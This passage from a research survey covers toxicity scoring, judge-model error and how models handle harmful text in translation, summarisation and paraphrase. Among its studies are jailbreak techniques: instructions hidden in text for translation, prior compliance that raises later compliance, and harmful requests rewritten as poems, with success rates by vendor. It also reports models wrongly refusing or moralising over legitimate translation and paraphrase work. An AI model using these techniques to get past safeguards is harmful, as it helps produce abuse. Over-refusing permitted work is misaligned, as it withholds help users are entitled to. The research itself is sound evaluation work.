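Some researchers have used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the general safety of a model, which is more than the tool can support. When other researchers compared the scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, no cut-off produced an F1 score above 0.33. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, where 1 is perfect.) Outsiders can also measure the scores' bias against African American English, but they cannot tell whether it came from the labellers, their instructions or the choice of comments, because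 Jigsaw did not document who labelled its training comments.

The survey also describes a circular practice in which researchers used Perspective both to select non-toxic training text for a model and to grade the trained model. If Perspective wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, the training text will contain less of that dialect, and the model will then get a better score for avoiding it.

Hartmann and colleagues argue for public measurement tools, and they acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Its commercial rivals may be no better. In tests on real-world data, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still beat the classifiers built by academics.

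Jigsaw also retrained the model without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% drop, although their counts give 46%. Of the 25,000 sentences in the top quarter of the scale in 2020, about 5,200 remained there.

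This drift changed how models compared with one another. HELM, the test suite from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, had ranked 37 models using scores collected at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the same outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, 24 models changed rank, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Detoxification papers have a similar problem if researchers score their own method today and copy the older methods' figures from earlier papers. Later versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so the newest method would tend to look better than it was.

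Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time. That will be impossible once the Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026. Nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the old scale or check a published score by repeating it. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

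Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 data sets. A researcher could run a new scorer on the same snippets to see how much its scores differ from Perspective's, but new outputs would still have no Perspective score. Perspective also has no obvious replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it may change while keeping the same name, which would repeat the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found.

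### Judge models

Many researchers now use judge models instead. A judge model receives the output, often with the request that prompted it, and a set of grading rules, then returns a label or a score. Judge models suit indirect requests better than Perspective does, because they can take into account that the user asked for a translation. Researchers can also write their own definition of toxicity into the rules, but the judge may not apply it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested safety judges in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean, and found that they mostly kept applying their default standard of what is unsafe even when instructed otherwise.

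The choice of judge can make a model look safe or unsafe. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) disguised 100 harmful requests in nine ways and gave the same 900 answers to eight judges. Each judge labelled every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Depending on the judge, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% for one target model and from zero to 19.9% for another. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language.

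Llama-3.1-8B labelled no answers as compliant, yet its labels matched those of the study's reference judge on 78.0% of answers. Most answers were refusals, so a judge could match the reference most of the time while missing every compliant answer. Llama-3.1-8B and two other small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasions. Among the remaining judges, the highest compliance rate was still two to nearly three times the lowest. Bin Safi had no definitive labels to compare against, but human raters found more compliance than the reference judge did in a small sample.

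*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests, and found them only slightly better than chance. People considered 1,437 of the answers harmful, or 22% (calculated from the paper's counts, because it prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round). The researchers had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right, so the result can't be taken as the judges' error rate on ordinary output. Still, one flagged answer may be weak evidence that an attack worked, particularly after many attempts. One attack randomly changed the letters of a request and tried up to 10,000 times. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after correction for false alarms it was the least successful.

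### Why indirect tasks are hard to score

Encoded output needs decoding before anyone can score it. There is no particular reason to expect Perspective to give "egnops" a high score, and a judge model might fail to decode it. Even after decoding, the researcher must decide whether a half-legible insult counts, because models make spelling mistakes when they write in code. Bin Safi's judges had no category for such answers. The reference judge labelled 99 of 100 answers to encoded requests as non-refusals, but none as compliance. The number of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100, depending on the judge.

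Toxicity scores also depend on the language of the text. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages, and Zulu is not among them. Even in supported languages, the same insult can score very differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive word that scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. A model that translated the English word accurately into Hindi would appear to have removed nearly all the toxicity.

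Judge models may be more accurate, at least in widely used languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 answers in ten languages as unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150. Those totals are close, but errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A separate comparison of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also produced similar totals. However, GPT-4o labelled 94 Swahili answers as invalid and Claude Haiku labelled 71, while neither labelled any English answers invalid. The success rate reported for Swahili may therefore depend on how the researcher counts invalid answers.

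Verse differs from the news-site comments on which Jigsaw trained Perspective, and from the ordinary answers that developers use to test judge models. The nearest evidence concerns stories. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers in several styles. Human annotators gave the story versions the same labels as the originals, but the judge from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, missed 36% of the harmful answers when they were written as stories, up from 12%. Two other judges also missed more of them, while a fourth, Llama Guard 3, missed slightly fewer. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made little difference. Poems may not have the same effect as stories, but good results on plain prose don't show that a judge can grade verse.

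A sentence can be offensive without containing any offensive words, as in "I'm sure your mother enjoys your singing". In this literature, implicit toxicity means hostility expressed through sarcasm, euphemism, metaphor or shared knowledge. Figurative language is common in verse, so scorers may be especially likely to miss implicit toxicity in poems.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 for toxic replies that avoided toxic words. Human annotators considered 57% of the replies toxic. The table shows how many toxic texts two scorers missed, first in older collections and then among these replies. The second scorer is an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, used as a judge.

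| Toxic texts | Missed by Perspective | Missed by text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets containing offensive keywords | 14.1% | 6.2% |
| Implicitly hateful tweets | 72.9% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written statements about minorities | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5's implicitly toxic replies | 96.7% | 58.5% |

Perspective already missed most implicit hostility before chat assistants began to write it. Of GPT-3.5's replies, 57% were toxic, and Perspective would have caught 3.3% of those, or about two in every hundred replies overall. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the model was hardly ever toxic. These results are for 2023 systems, and current judges may do much better. Wen and colleagues found that training classifiers on such replies helped. But Perspective has remained in use, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* lists implicit toxicity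 among Perspective's weaknesses.

### Small errors and low toxicity rates

Even an accurate judge can badly overstate a low rate of toxicity. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 50 of them toxic, and the judge misclassifies 8% of each kind. It flags 46 of the 50 toxic replies, but also 76 of the 950 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 122 in 1,000, or about 12%, when the true rate is 5%, and most of the flagged replies are harmless.

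The general formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give in an equivalent form, is

measured rate = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

where *t* is the true rate, *m* the share of toxic replies that the judge misses, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. False alarms dominate when toxicity is rare, because there are so many more harmless replies to get wrong. They also make improvements look smaller. If a remedy cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 12.2% to 8.8%, so an 80% reduction would look like one of less than 30%.

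This example assumes that the two error rates are equal. The 8% figure matches a benchmark of riddles and ciphers, discussed below, whose judge was 92% accurate, but overall accuracy doesn't show how the errors split between missed toxic replies and wrongly flagged harmless ones. If the judge missed 14% of toxic replies and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, the average of the two error rates would still be 8%, but the measured rate would be about 6%. If it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 14%, the measured rate would be about 18%.

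A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

*t* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the first example this gives (0.122 − 0.08)/0.84, or 5%. To estimate *m* and *f*, people must label a sample of the outputs, and the correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on that sample as on the outputs being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. The same caution should apply to different forms of a request.

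In the story experiment, the HarmBench judge wrongly flagged 22% of harmless answers in their original form and 14% in story form. It also missed more of the harmful answers in story form. If exactly 20% of a model's answers were harmful in both forms, the judge would flag 35% of the originals and 24% of the stories. Asking for a story would seem to have made the model safer, when only the judge's errors had changed. Separate human labels for each form would prevent this mistake, but they are expensive. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge misses 10% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones, it takes about 200 labels to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. That range is still too wide to distinguish a toxicity rate of 5% from one of 12%.

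## The same harmful text given to different tasks

A researcher can test whether the task affects what a model will write by giving the model the same text with different requests. For example, the researcher could ask it to summarise a page of abuse about a neighbour's singing, translate the page into Chinese, or correct its capital letters. If the model refuses one request and complies with the others, the text alone can't explain the difference.

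Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a large comparison of this kind in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, using Llama 2, a family of chat models from Meta. Llama 2 complied most often when asked to summarize harmful documents and least often when asked to translate them.

### Eight requests for each document

Fu and colleagues needed documents that a safety-trained model would not normally write, so they used an automated attack to make two models answer 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. This produced 8,386 answers, of which 6,985 remained after the researchers removed those that were repetitive or not in English. The requests cover subjects such as bomb-making and tax fraud, so the experiment measured willingness to process harmful documents in general, not toxic language. The researchers picked out the 1,000 "most harmful" and 1,000 "least harmful" documents with a toxicity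 classifier, Detoxify, so a politely worded guide to bomb-making could count as one of the least harmful.

Each document went to the model with one of seven tasks, or with no task at all. Translation was always from English into Chinese. A program then searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the document as processed if it found none. The table gives the share of documents that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 processed. (The figures for all documents are worked out from other rates in the paper.)

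| Task | All 6,985 documents | Most harmful 1,000 | Least harmful 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 26.0% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Label the sentiment | 18.9% | 10.5% | 31.4% |
| Restore capital letters | 16.0% | 7.1% | 30.6% |
| Answer a question about the text | 12.8% | 9.4% | 23.6% |
| Assign a topic | 12.7% | 7.1% | 25.4% |
| No task | 11.6% | 7.2% | 24.1% |
| Predict the next sentence | 8.7% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
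| Translate | 7.7% | 2.3% | 19.0% |

Compared with giving the model a document and no task, asking for a summary more than doubled how often it responded, while asking for a translation made it respond about a third less often.

The 13-billion-parameter version also processed the most documents when asked to summarize them (28.5%) and the fewest when asked to translate them (10.5%). But it processed only about 11% when asked a question or given no task, so its rate for translation was hardly unusual. On the least harmful documents, it refused questions slightly more often than translations. The evidence that Llama 2 readily summarizes harmful text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is especially likely to refuse to translate it.

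Refusal rates did not correspond to how much harm the output could do. When Fu and colleagues scored the outputs for harmfulness, summaries, translations and recapitalized texts scored high because they kept much of the source. Sentiment labels scored low, since a label such as "negative" is harmless whatever the document contains. Yet Llama 2 refused sentiment labeling more often than summarization.

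A reply without a stock refusal phrase isn't necessarily a completed task, although manual checks suggested that the models generally did what they were asked. A model asked to translate into Chinese may also refuse in Chinese, and a search for English refusal phrases would count that refusal as a translation. This error would raise the measured completion rate for translation, so it can't explain why translation had the lowest rate.

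Fu and colleagues also tried five wordings of each task and found a similar pattern. They left out Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B because these models processed harmful documents almost every time, so the choice of task could make little difference.

### How an earlier reply affects the next one

Fu and colleagues then asked for a summary followed by a second task in the same conversation. On the most harmful documents, the 7-billion-parameter model's translation rate rose from 2.3% to 21.0%, an increase of 813%, but the model still refused to translate about four documents in five.

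A chat model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own previous answers. After it summarizes a document, the conversation therefore includes an example of it complying. If the model always repeated its first decision, it would translate the documents it had just summarized and refuse the rest, so the summarization and translation rates would match. The rates are close on most of the document sets. The last two rows of the table cover 1,000 documents chosen for varied topics and 1,000 long answers from BeaverTails, another safety collection.

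| Documents | Translation alone | Translation after a summary | Summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,985 | 7.7% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| Most harmful | 2.3% | 21.0% | 17.4% |
| Least harmful | 19.0% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Varied topics | 10.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 7.7% | 32.8% | 34.4% |

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because on varied topics the model presumably translated some documents that it had just refused to summarize. The 13-billion-parameter model also behaved differently, although Fu and colleagues describe its results as essentially identical. After a summary, its translation rate on the full set rose only from 10.5% to 15.7%, about half its rate for summaries, so it must have summarized many documents and then refused to translate them.

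An earlier task can also lower the rate. When the smaller model first had to translate a BeaverTails document, which it usually refused to do, its rate fell in six of the eight conditions. For a document with no task, it fell from 32.1% to 13.8%. Sentiment labelling was an odd exception. Its rate rose to between 66% and 77% after any other task, including translation, so its large rise after a summary (from 18.9% to 75.2% on the full set) is not evidence that summaries have a special effect.

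The earlier document doesn't have to be harmful. The model translated 36.7% of the most harmful set after summarizing each document and labeling its sentiment, and 43.9% after doing those two tasks on an unrelated harmless text instead. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model has a kind of inertia and keeps answering without reassessing each new input.

Something similar probably explains the researchers' best-known result for a larger model, in which Google's Gemini Pro summarized 28 of 100 documents but translated only four. Gemini had worked through all the documents in one long conversation. When the researchers started a new conversation for each document, it summarized 42 and translated 39, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper reports this second pair of numbers only in an appendix. The Gemini results are good evidence that earlier replies matter, but they do little to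 show that its safeguards were stricter for translation than for summarization. The researchers tried only a handful of examples on GPT-4, by hand, so the evidence for a gap between the two tasks comes almost entirely from Llama 2.

### Training balance and document length

Fu and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in training causes the differences between tasks. Instruction tuning teaches a model to be useful at many tasks, including summarizing and translating. Safety training mostly teaches it to refuse harmful questions that come without a document. A model might therefore learn to refuse "How do I make a bomb?" but not a request to summarize bomb-making instructions.

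This could explain why a model processes documents that it would refuse to write, but not why summarization and translation were at opposite ends of the ranking, since both are standard tasks in instruction tuning. Fu and colleagues didn't measure how often each task appeared in Llama 2's training data or retrain a model with a different balance of tasks to see whether the gap closed.

They also tested the effect of length, reasoning that if safety training uses mostly short texts, it should work less well on long ones. They compared the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails with the 1,000 shortest and a random 1,000. The model processed the longest answers most often in most conditions; the exceptions were restoring capitals and predicting the next sentence. However, the three sets contained different answers, and the long ones may deal with milder subjects or include more harmless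 padding, either of which could lower the refusal rate.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to translate hateful passages and lengthened the input by repeating the same passage. This made little difference to the share of harmful translations for four of the models. The share rose by up to 8 percentage points for Llama 2 and up to 21 for Llama 3, but only when the input was close to the longest the model could take.

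Mixing the hateful passages with harmless ones had a bigger effect. Chu and colleagues kept the total length at about 1,000 tokens and varied the hateful share from 10% to 100%. Four of the six models, including both Llamas, produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points less often when the whole input was hateful than when a tenth of it was. Some of the apparent length effect in Fu and colleagues' results may therefore be due to dilution.

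The Llama 2 experiment does not separate the effects of other differences between summarization and translation. A translation keeps the entire source, while a summary can leave out the worst parts. The translation task also requires the model to write in Chinese, and Llama 2 learned mostly from English. Fu and colleagues report no results for harmless documents, so their experiment doesn't show how often Llama 2 would have declined to translate an ordinary long text.

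### Is translation an easy route to toxic text?

The Llama 2 results suggest that the model was less willing to translate harmful text than to perform other tasks on it, although people often assume that a model will translate abuse it would refuse to write. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and few researchers have repeated the comparison on newer models. In the closest study, Chu and colleagues found that translation produced harmful output more often than any of the other eight tasks they tried.

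The researchers generated 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, averaging about 311 tokens, with a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They combined each text with each of nine tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025. They used OpenAI's moderation service to classify each output as harmful or not. Averaged over the nine models, 51.2% of translations were harmful, compared with 40.0% of summaries and 31.9% of polished texts. Gemini 3 Pro's translations were harmful 61% of the time, and those of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 96% of the time.

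Chu and colleagues' results differ from Fu and colleagues' partly because the teams counted different things. Suppose a model summarizes the page of abuse as "The writer dislikes the neighbour's singing". Fu and colleagues would count this as a processed document, because the model didn't refuse, while Chu and colleagues would count it as harmless output. A full translation would count against the model in both experiments. Translation could therefore come first in Chu and colleagues' ranking even if the models refused translations and summaries equally often. Chu and colleagues don't report refusal rates by task, which would settle this.

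Differences between the models and texts could also contribute. The language probably doesn't, since both teams asked for Chinese. The moderation service also adds some error. Its labels matched human labels on about 81% of a sample of 600 outputs, and its error rate may differ between tasks.

The overall averages are also a poor guide to toxic language, because many of the texts described violence, sex or self-harm. The next table shows the average number of tasks, out of nine, that led to harmful output for a text in each of three categories.

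| Model | Hate | Harassment | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 1.11 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.38 | 3.08 | 6.42 |
| Qwen3 | 1.72 | 3.85 | 5.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.88 | 3.96 | 7.19 |
| Average of all nine models | 0.88 | 1.76 | 4.81 |

On average, models produced harmful output least often from hateful texts and most often from graphically violent ones. Still, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output from hateful texts more than five times as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and from harassing texts nearly three times as often. OpenAI's move away from blanket refusals may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't test that. There were only 53 harassing texts, so small differences between models on them mean little.

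The models produced harmful text much less often when they had to supply the hostility themselves. Only 7.1% of outputs were harmful when the task was to write new posts about an invented ethnic group, on the same topic as a harmful text. Chu and colleagues also used 94 hateful texts to compare two versions of a post-writing task. In one, the model could use only the supplied text, and in the other it could also draw on its own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful rate was 32 percentage points higher when it was limited to the supplied text, and three other models showed smaller increases. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful in either version.

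Users can therefore easily get some recent models to translate existing abuse into another language, though this was hard with Llama 2. A translation may be all a harasser needs to insult someone in a language the harasser doesn't speak, but asking for one is a poor way to get a model to invent new abuse.

The models that translated hateful text seem to have been able to recognize it. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94 hateful texts when simply asked to, but only about 28% when also asked to check the text for safety first. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell below 5%. Chu and colleagues conclude that these models can distinguish harmful content from harmless content but don't always do so while carrying out a task. Like Fu and colleagues, they point to a gap in the training data. They found nothing resembling a translation request in 500 examples from a widely used public collection of safety-training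 data. But the two teams use much the same gap to explain opposite rankings of translation, so it can't fully explain either.

### When a refusal is the mistake

Researchers disagree about whether a model should translate abusive text. Chu and colleagues think it should behave like a professional translator, and they cite a code of ethics that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a machine translation system for many languages, argues that a general-purpose system should translate any text adequately, including toxic language, without adding toxicity that wasn't in the source. By this standard, translating "your singing is poor" as "your singing is vile" is a serious error, but the same output is correct if the source means "your singing is vile".

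The second standard suits a moderator who has to judge a complaint in an unfamiliar language. Researchers at Meta tested systems that translate comments into English and then classify them as toxic or not. They report in *Translate, then Detect* (2025) that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 declined to translate some toxic comments, which are the ones such a system most needs to detect. Maskey, Yadav and colleagues likewise found in *SafeConstellations* that models kept refusing harmful text when the task was harmless, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

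Language models sometimes refuse to translate text for reasons other than harm. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) includes examples of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 declining to translate one passage because it was offensive and another because it might be a copyrighted song lyric. Counting refusals without regard to the reasons would group these two together.

Models also refuse some paraphrase requests, even when the user wants a politer text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful posts while keeping the meaning. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These figures count a reply as a refusal if it rewrote the post but added unwanted moral advice.

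The refused posts were generally more toxic than the average post in the same collection. Swear words seemed to matter less, since in one collection only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any. Posts about nationality and religion were also overrepresented among the refusals, at 1.63 and 1.49 times their share of the data as a whole. Length did not consistently predict refusal, but most of the posts were short, so this is weak evidence about the long documents that Fu and colleagues used.

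Im and colleagues treat every refusal to rewrite a post in polite language as a mistake. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts translation and sentiment analysis as benign but rephrasing as potentially harmful. Both approaches make some sense, because a user who asks for a paraphrase of an insult may want a milder version or a sharper one.

### When the text contains an instruction

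The supplied text can itself be an instruction. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of the sentence "Write a rude remark about my neighbour's hat." A correct reply is the same sentence in French, which is harmless. But the model may instead treat the sentence as a request and write a rude remark about the hat, because the sentence and the user's actual request are in the same message with no firm boundary between them.

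Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Jailbreak*, built a test around this ambiguity. The text to be processed was always an instruction to write a toxic sentence about a protected group, such as immigrants or disabled people. They combined 13 templates with 16 names for such groups and put the task either before or after the text, which made 416 prompts. Three models answered each prompt 30 times. Unlike the other comparisons in this section, the test measured new toxic language and not the repetition of something that the user had supplied. (The rules for human labellers also counted excessive praise of a group as unsafe.)

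The table shows how often each model wrote something unsafe. ChatGLM2 and BELLE are open Chinese-English models, and the ChatGPT version is a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023.

| Task | ChatGLM2-6B | BELLE-7B-2M | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Chinese | 75.3% | 50.4% | 22.6% |
| Paraphrase | 72.2% | 54.3% | 7.3% |
| Refine | 52.1% | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| Polish | 85.3% | 93.6% | 24.9% |
| Translate, with the text labelled as a sentence | 24.7% | 3.1% | 12.1% |

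The tasks do not rank consistently by safety. ChatGPT was safer when paraphrasing than when translating, but the difference was small for the other two models. Small changes in wording could matter as much as the task. When Qiu and colleagues changed the adjective that described the toxic sentence, ChatGPT's unsafe rate on the translation task ranged from 1.0% to 57.0%.

The figures for paraphrasing, refining and polishing are also less certain than those in the first row. People labelled the replies to the basic translation prompts, and a classifier trained on those labels classified the rest. It was over 99% accurate at telling safe replies from unsafe ones on two other sets of translation prompts. The paper doesn't report its accuracy on these three tasks, where a correct reply would be in English instead of Chinese.

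A safe reply was often not a translation either. On the basic translation prompts, ChatGPT gave 743 safe replies out of 960, but only 13 of them translated the text. In the others it refused, argued or otherwise failed to do the task. ChatGLM2 never produced a correct translation on these prompts. BELLE did so 401 times, which is 84% of its safe replies. (The paper defines its measure of "robustness" in this way, but its table divides by all 960 replies and gives 41.8%.)

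All three models wrote toxic sentences more often when the task came after the text. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the training examples usually put the instruction first, so the models had learned to treat whatever came first as the instruction.

A control experiment with harmless text supports the idea that the models confused text with instructions. When the text was a plain statement, all three models translated it almost every time, whether the translation task came before or after it. When the text was an instruction to write a friendly sentence about the wind, ChatGLM2 and BELLE wrote the sentence in all 30 attempts, in either position. ChatGPT also wrote it every time when the task came last, but when the task came first, it sometimes translated the instruction, sometimes wrote about the wind and sometimes did both.

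Labelling the text helped BELLE most. With the label, BELLE translated the instruction about the wind every time, whether the task came first or last. The same kind of label cut its unsafe rate from 50.4% to 3.1%. ChatGLM2 benefited only when the task came first, and ChatGPT still wrote about the wind whenever the task came last.

A model therefore gives a toxic reply in this test only if it obeys the text instead of translating it and its safety training then fails to make it refuse. ChatGPT often took the text as a request and then refused it, which accounts for many of its safe but useless replies. When the attack succeeds, the model hasn't translated anything, so these results are not evidence that translation bypasses safety training.

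The same confusion can disrupt translation when no toxic language is involved. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) put an instruction before ordinary questions to answer them instead of translating them. They extended an earlier version of this test to all the language pairs of a 2024 machine translation competition. The rates in *Latent Jailbreak* describe three systems from 2023. There seems to be no published repeat on models from 2025 or 2026, so the rates for current assistants may be very different.

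## The same request reworded as verse, paraphrase or another language

Instead of supplying an insult for translation, a user can ask the model to write one and put the request in rhyme, in a frightened tone, with emojis or in Zulu. Researchers compare these reworded requests with a plain version, which is fair only if the user is asking for the same thing in both. In the studies that tried several kinds of rewriting, replacing the explicit harmful words usually affected the results more than adding decoration, but it can also change what the user is asking for.

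Most of these studies measured compliance with harmful requests in general. Only the paraphrase experiments scored the toxicity of the answers.

### Twenty hand-written poems

The best-known result comes from Icaro Lab, a research group in Rome. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each described a short metaphorical scene and ended with an explicit instruction. They sent every poem once to 25 models from nine companies, and 62% of the answers were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano gave none.

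Three judge models labelled the answers, and people reviewed the unclear cases. An answer was unsafe if it gave instructions, technical details or other real help with something harmful, or if it went along with the request. Safe answers included vague remarks about the poem's imagery as well as refusals.

The poems had little to do with toxic language. In the paper's results for each poem, poems about cyberattacks succeeded 78% of the time on average, those about AI systems escaping human control 68%, those about weapons of mass destruction 53% and those about manipulating people 44%. The poem closest to toxic language, about psychological abuse, had the lowest success rate of all 20, at 24%.

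Bisconti and colleagues give no results for prose versions of these poems, so we can't tell from the 62% how much difference the verse made. A later experiment at the same laboratory suggests that some of the models might have answered the same requests in prose. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Qwen3-14B, 20 poems on the same four subjects and a prose version of each. People judged seven of the answers to the poems (35%) and six of the answers to the prose (30%) unsafe. Twenty pairs and one model are too few to show that verse has no effect.

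The poems may also be a favourable selection. One table calls them the "Top 20" without explaining what they were chosen from.

### Twelve hundred requests turned into verse

The same study includes a better test, with a prose baseline. Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. All 25 models answered both versions, for a total of about 60,000 answers. The requests succeeded 8.1% of the time in prose and 43.1% of the time in verse.

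The next table gives the rates by company. The last column averages the paper's results for each company's models on the 20 hand-written poems.

| Company | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse | 20 hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.0% | 52.2% | 75% |
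| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |

The differences between companies are larger than the average effect of verse. A low rate of unsafe answers to prose doesn't guarantee a low rate on verse, since Qwen's models did better than Meta's on prose but worse on verse. The paper's title calls the method universal, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). At the other extreme, Qwen3-Max's rate rose from 2.9% on prose to 55.4% on verse, which seems to be the source of the paper's headline claim of an increase of up to 18 times. Across all models, the rate rose about fivefold.

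Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be safer because they can't work out what the metaphors mean. The GPT-5 family fits this idea. Its largest model gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the verse requests, the middle one to 3.7% and the smallest to 1.5%. But of OpenAI's two open models, the smaller gave unsafe answers to 23.3% and the larger to 8.9%.

Verse raised the success rate in all 12 of the benchmark's categories.

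| Category | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.1% | 52.8% |
| Non-violent crimes | 10.8% | 50.1% |
| Defamation | 12.4% | 48.4% |
| Violent crimes | 9.0% | 46.6% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 6.8% | 45.1% |
| Intellectual property | 7.9% | 44.2% |
| Specialized advice | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Sex-related crimes | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| Hate | 5.4% | 39.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 6.3% | 37.0% |
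| Suicide and self-harm | 8.3% | 36.8% |
| Sexual content | 11.9% | 36.5% |

Hate, the category nearest to toxic language, accounts for 100 of the 1,200 requests. Its rise from 5.4% to 39.7% is good evidence that verse made these models more willing to help with hateful requests. It is weaker evidence of how rude the answers were, because the judges looked for harmful help and nobody scored toxicity.

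### Did the poems ask for the same thing?

Bisconti and colleagues say they told DeepSeek-R1 to preserve each request faithfully and not to make it more harmful. They then discarded poems that no longer fit their original category, which were fewer than 1% of the total. However, the request in a poem can differ from the original and still fit the same category.

Sorokoletova and colleagues later published the instructions they gave the same model, DeepSeek-R1, to turn the same benchmark into verse. They told it to preserve the intent of the original, but also to mask the request and have the poem ask for practical guidance. Suppose the plain request asks why people laugh at a neighbour's hat, and the poem asks how to get more people to laugh at it. The poem now asks for practical help, so a judge looking for such help is more likely to call the answer unsafe. If the 2025 study used similar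 instructions, some of its increase may come from such changes. The poems in the later study were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, so length differed as well as style.

The choice of judges is another weakness. All three judges were among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the poems. Human reviewers checked 600 of the answers, about 1% of the total, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the reviewers and the judges.

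*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, December 2025) raised several of these problems. The paper critiques the Icaro study and proposes tests that would vary metre and stress in Portuguese verse, but it reports no experiment in Portuguese. Queiroz objects that the study doesn't separate rhyme, metre, metaphor and line breaks, so the effect might come from any unfamiliar or complex writing. He also points out that the researchers withheld the poems for security reasons, which makes the result hard for others to check. He says that the study lacks results by model and by category of risk, but it reports both.

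### Which part of a poem matters

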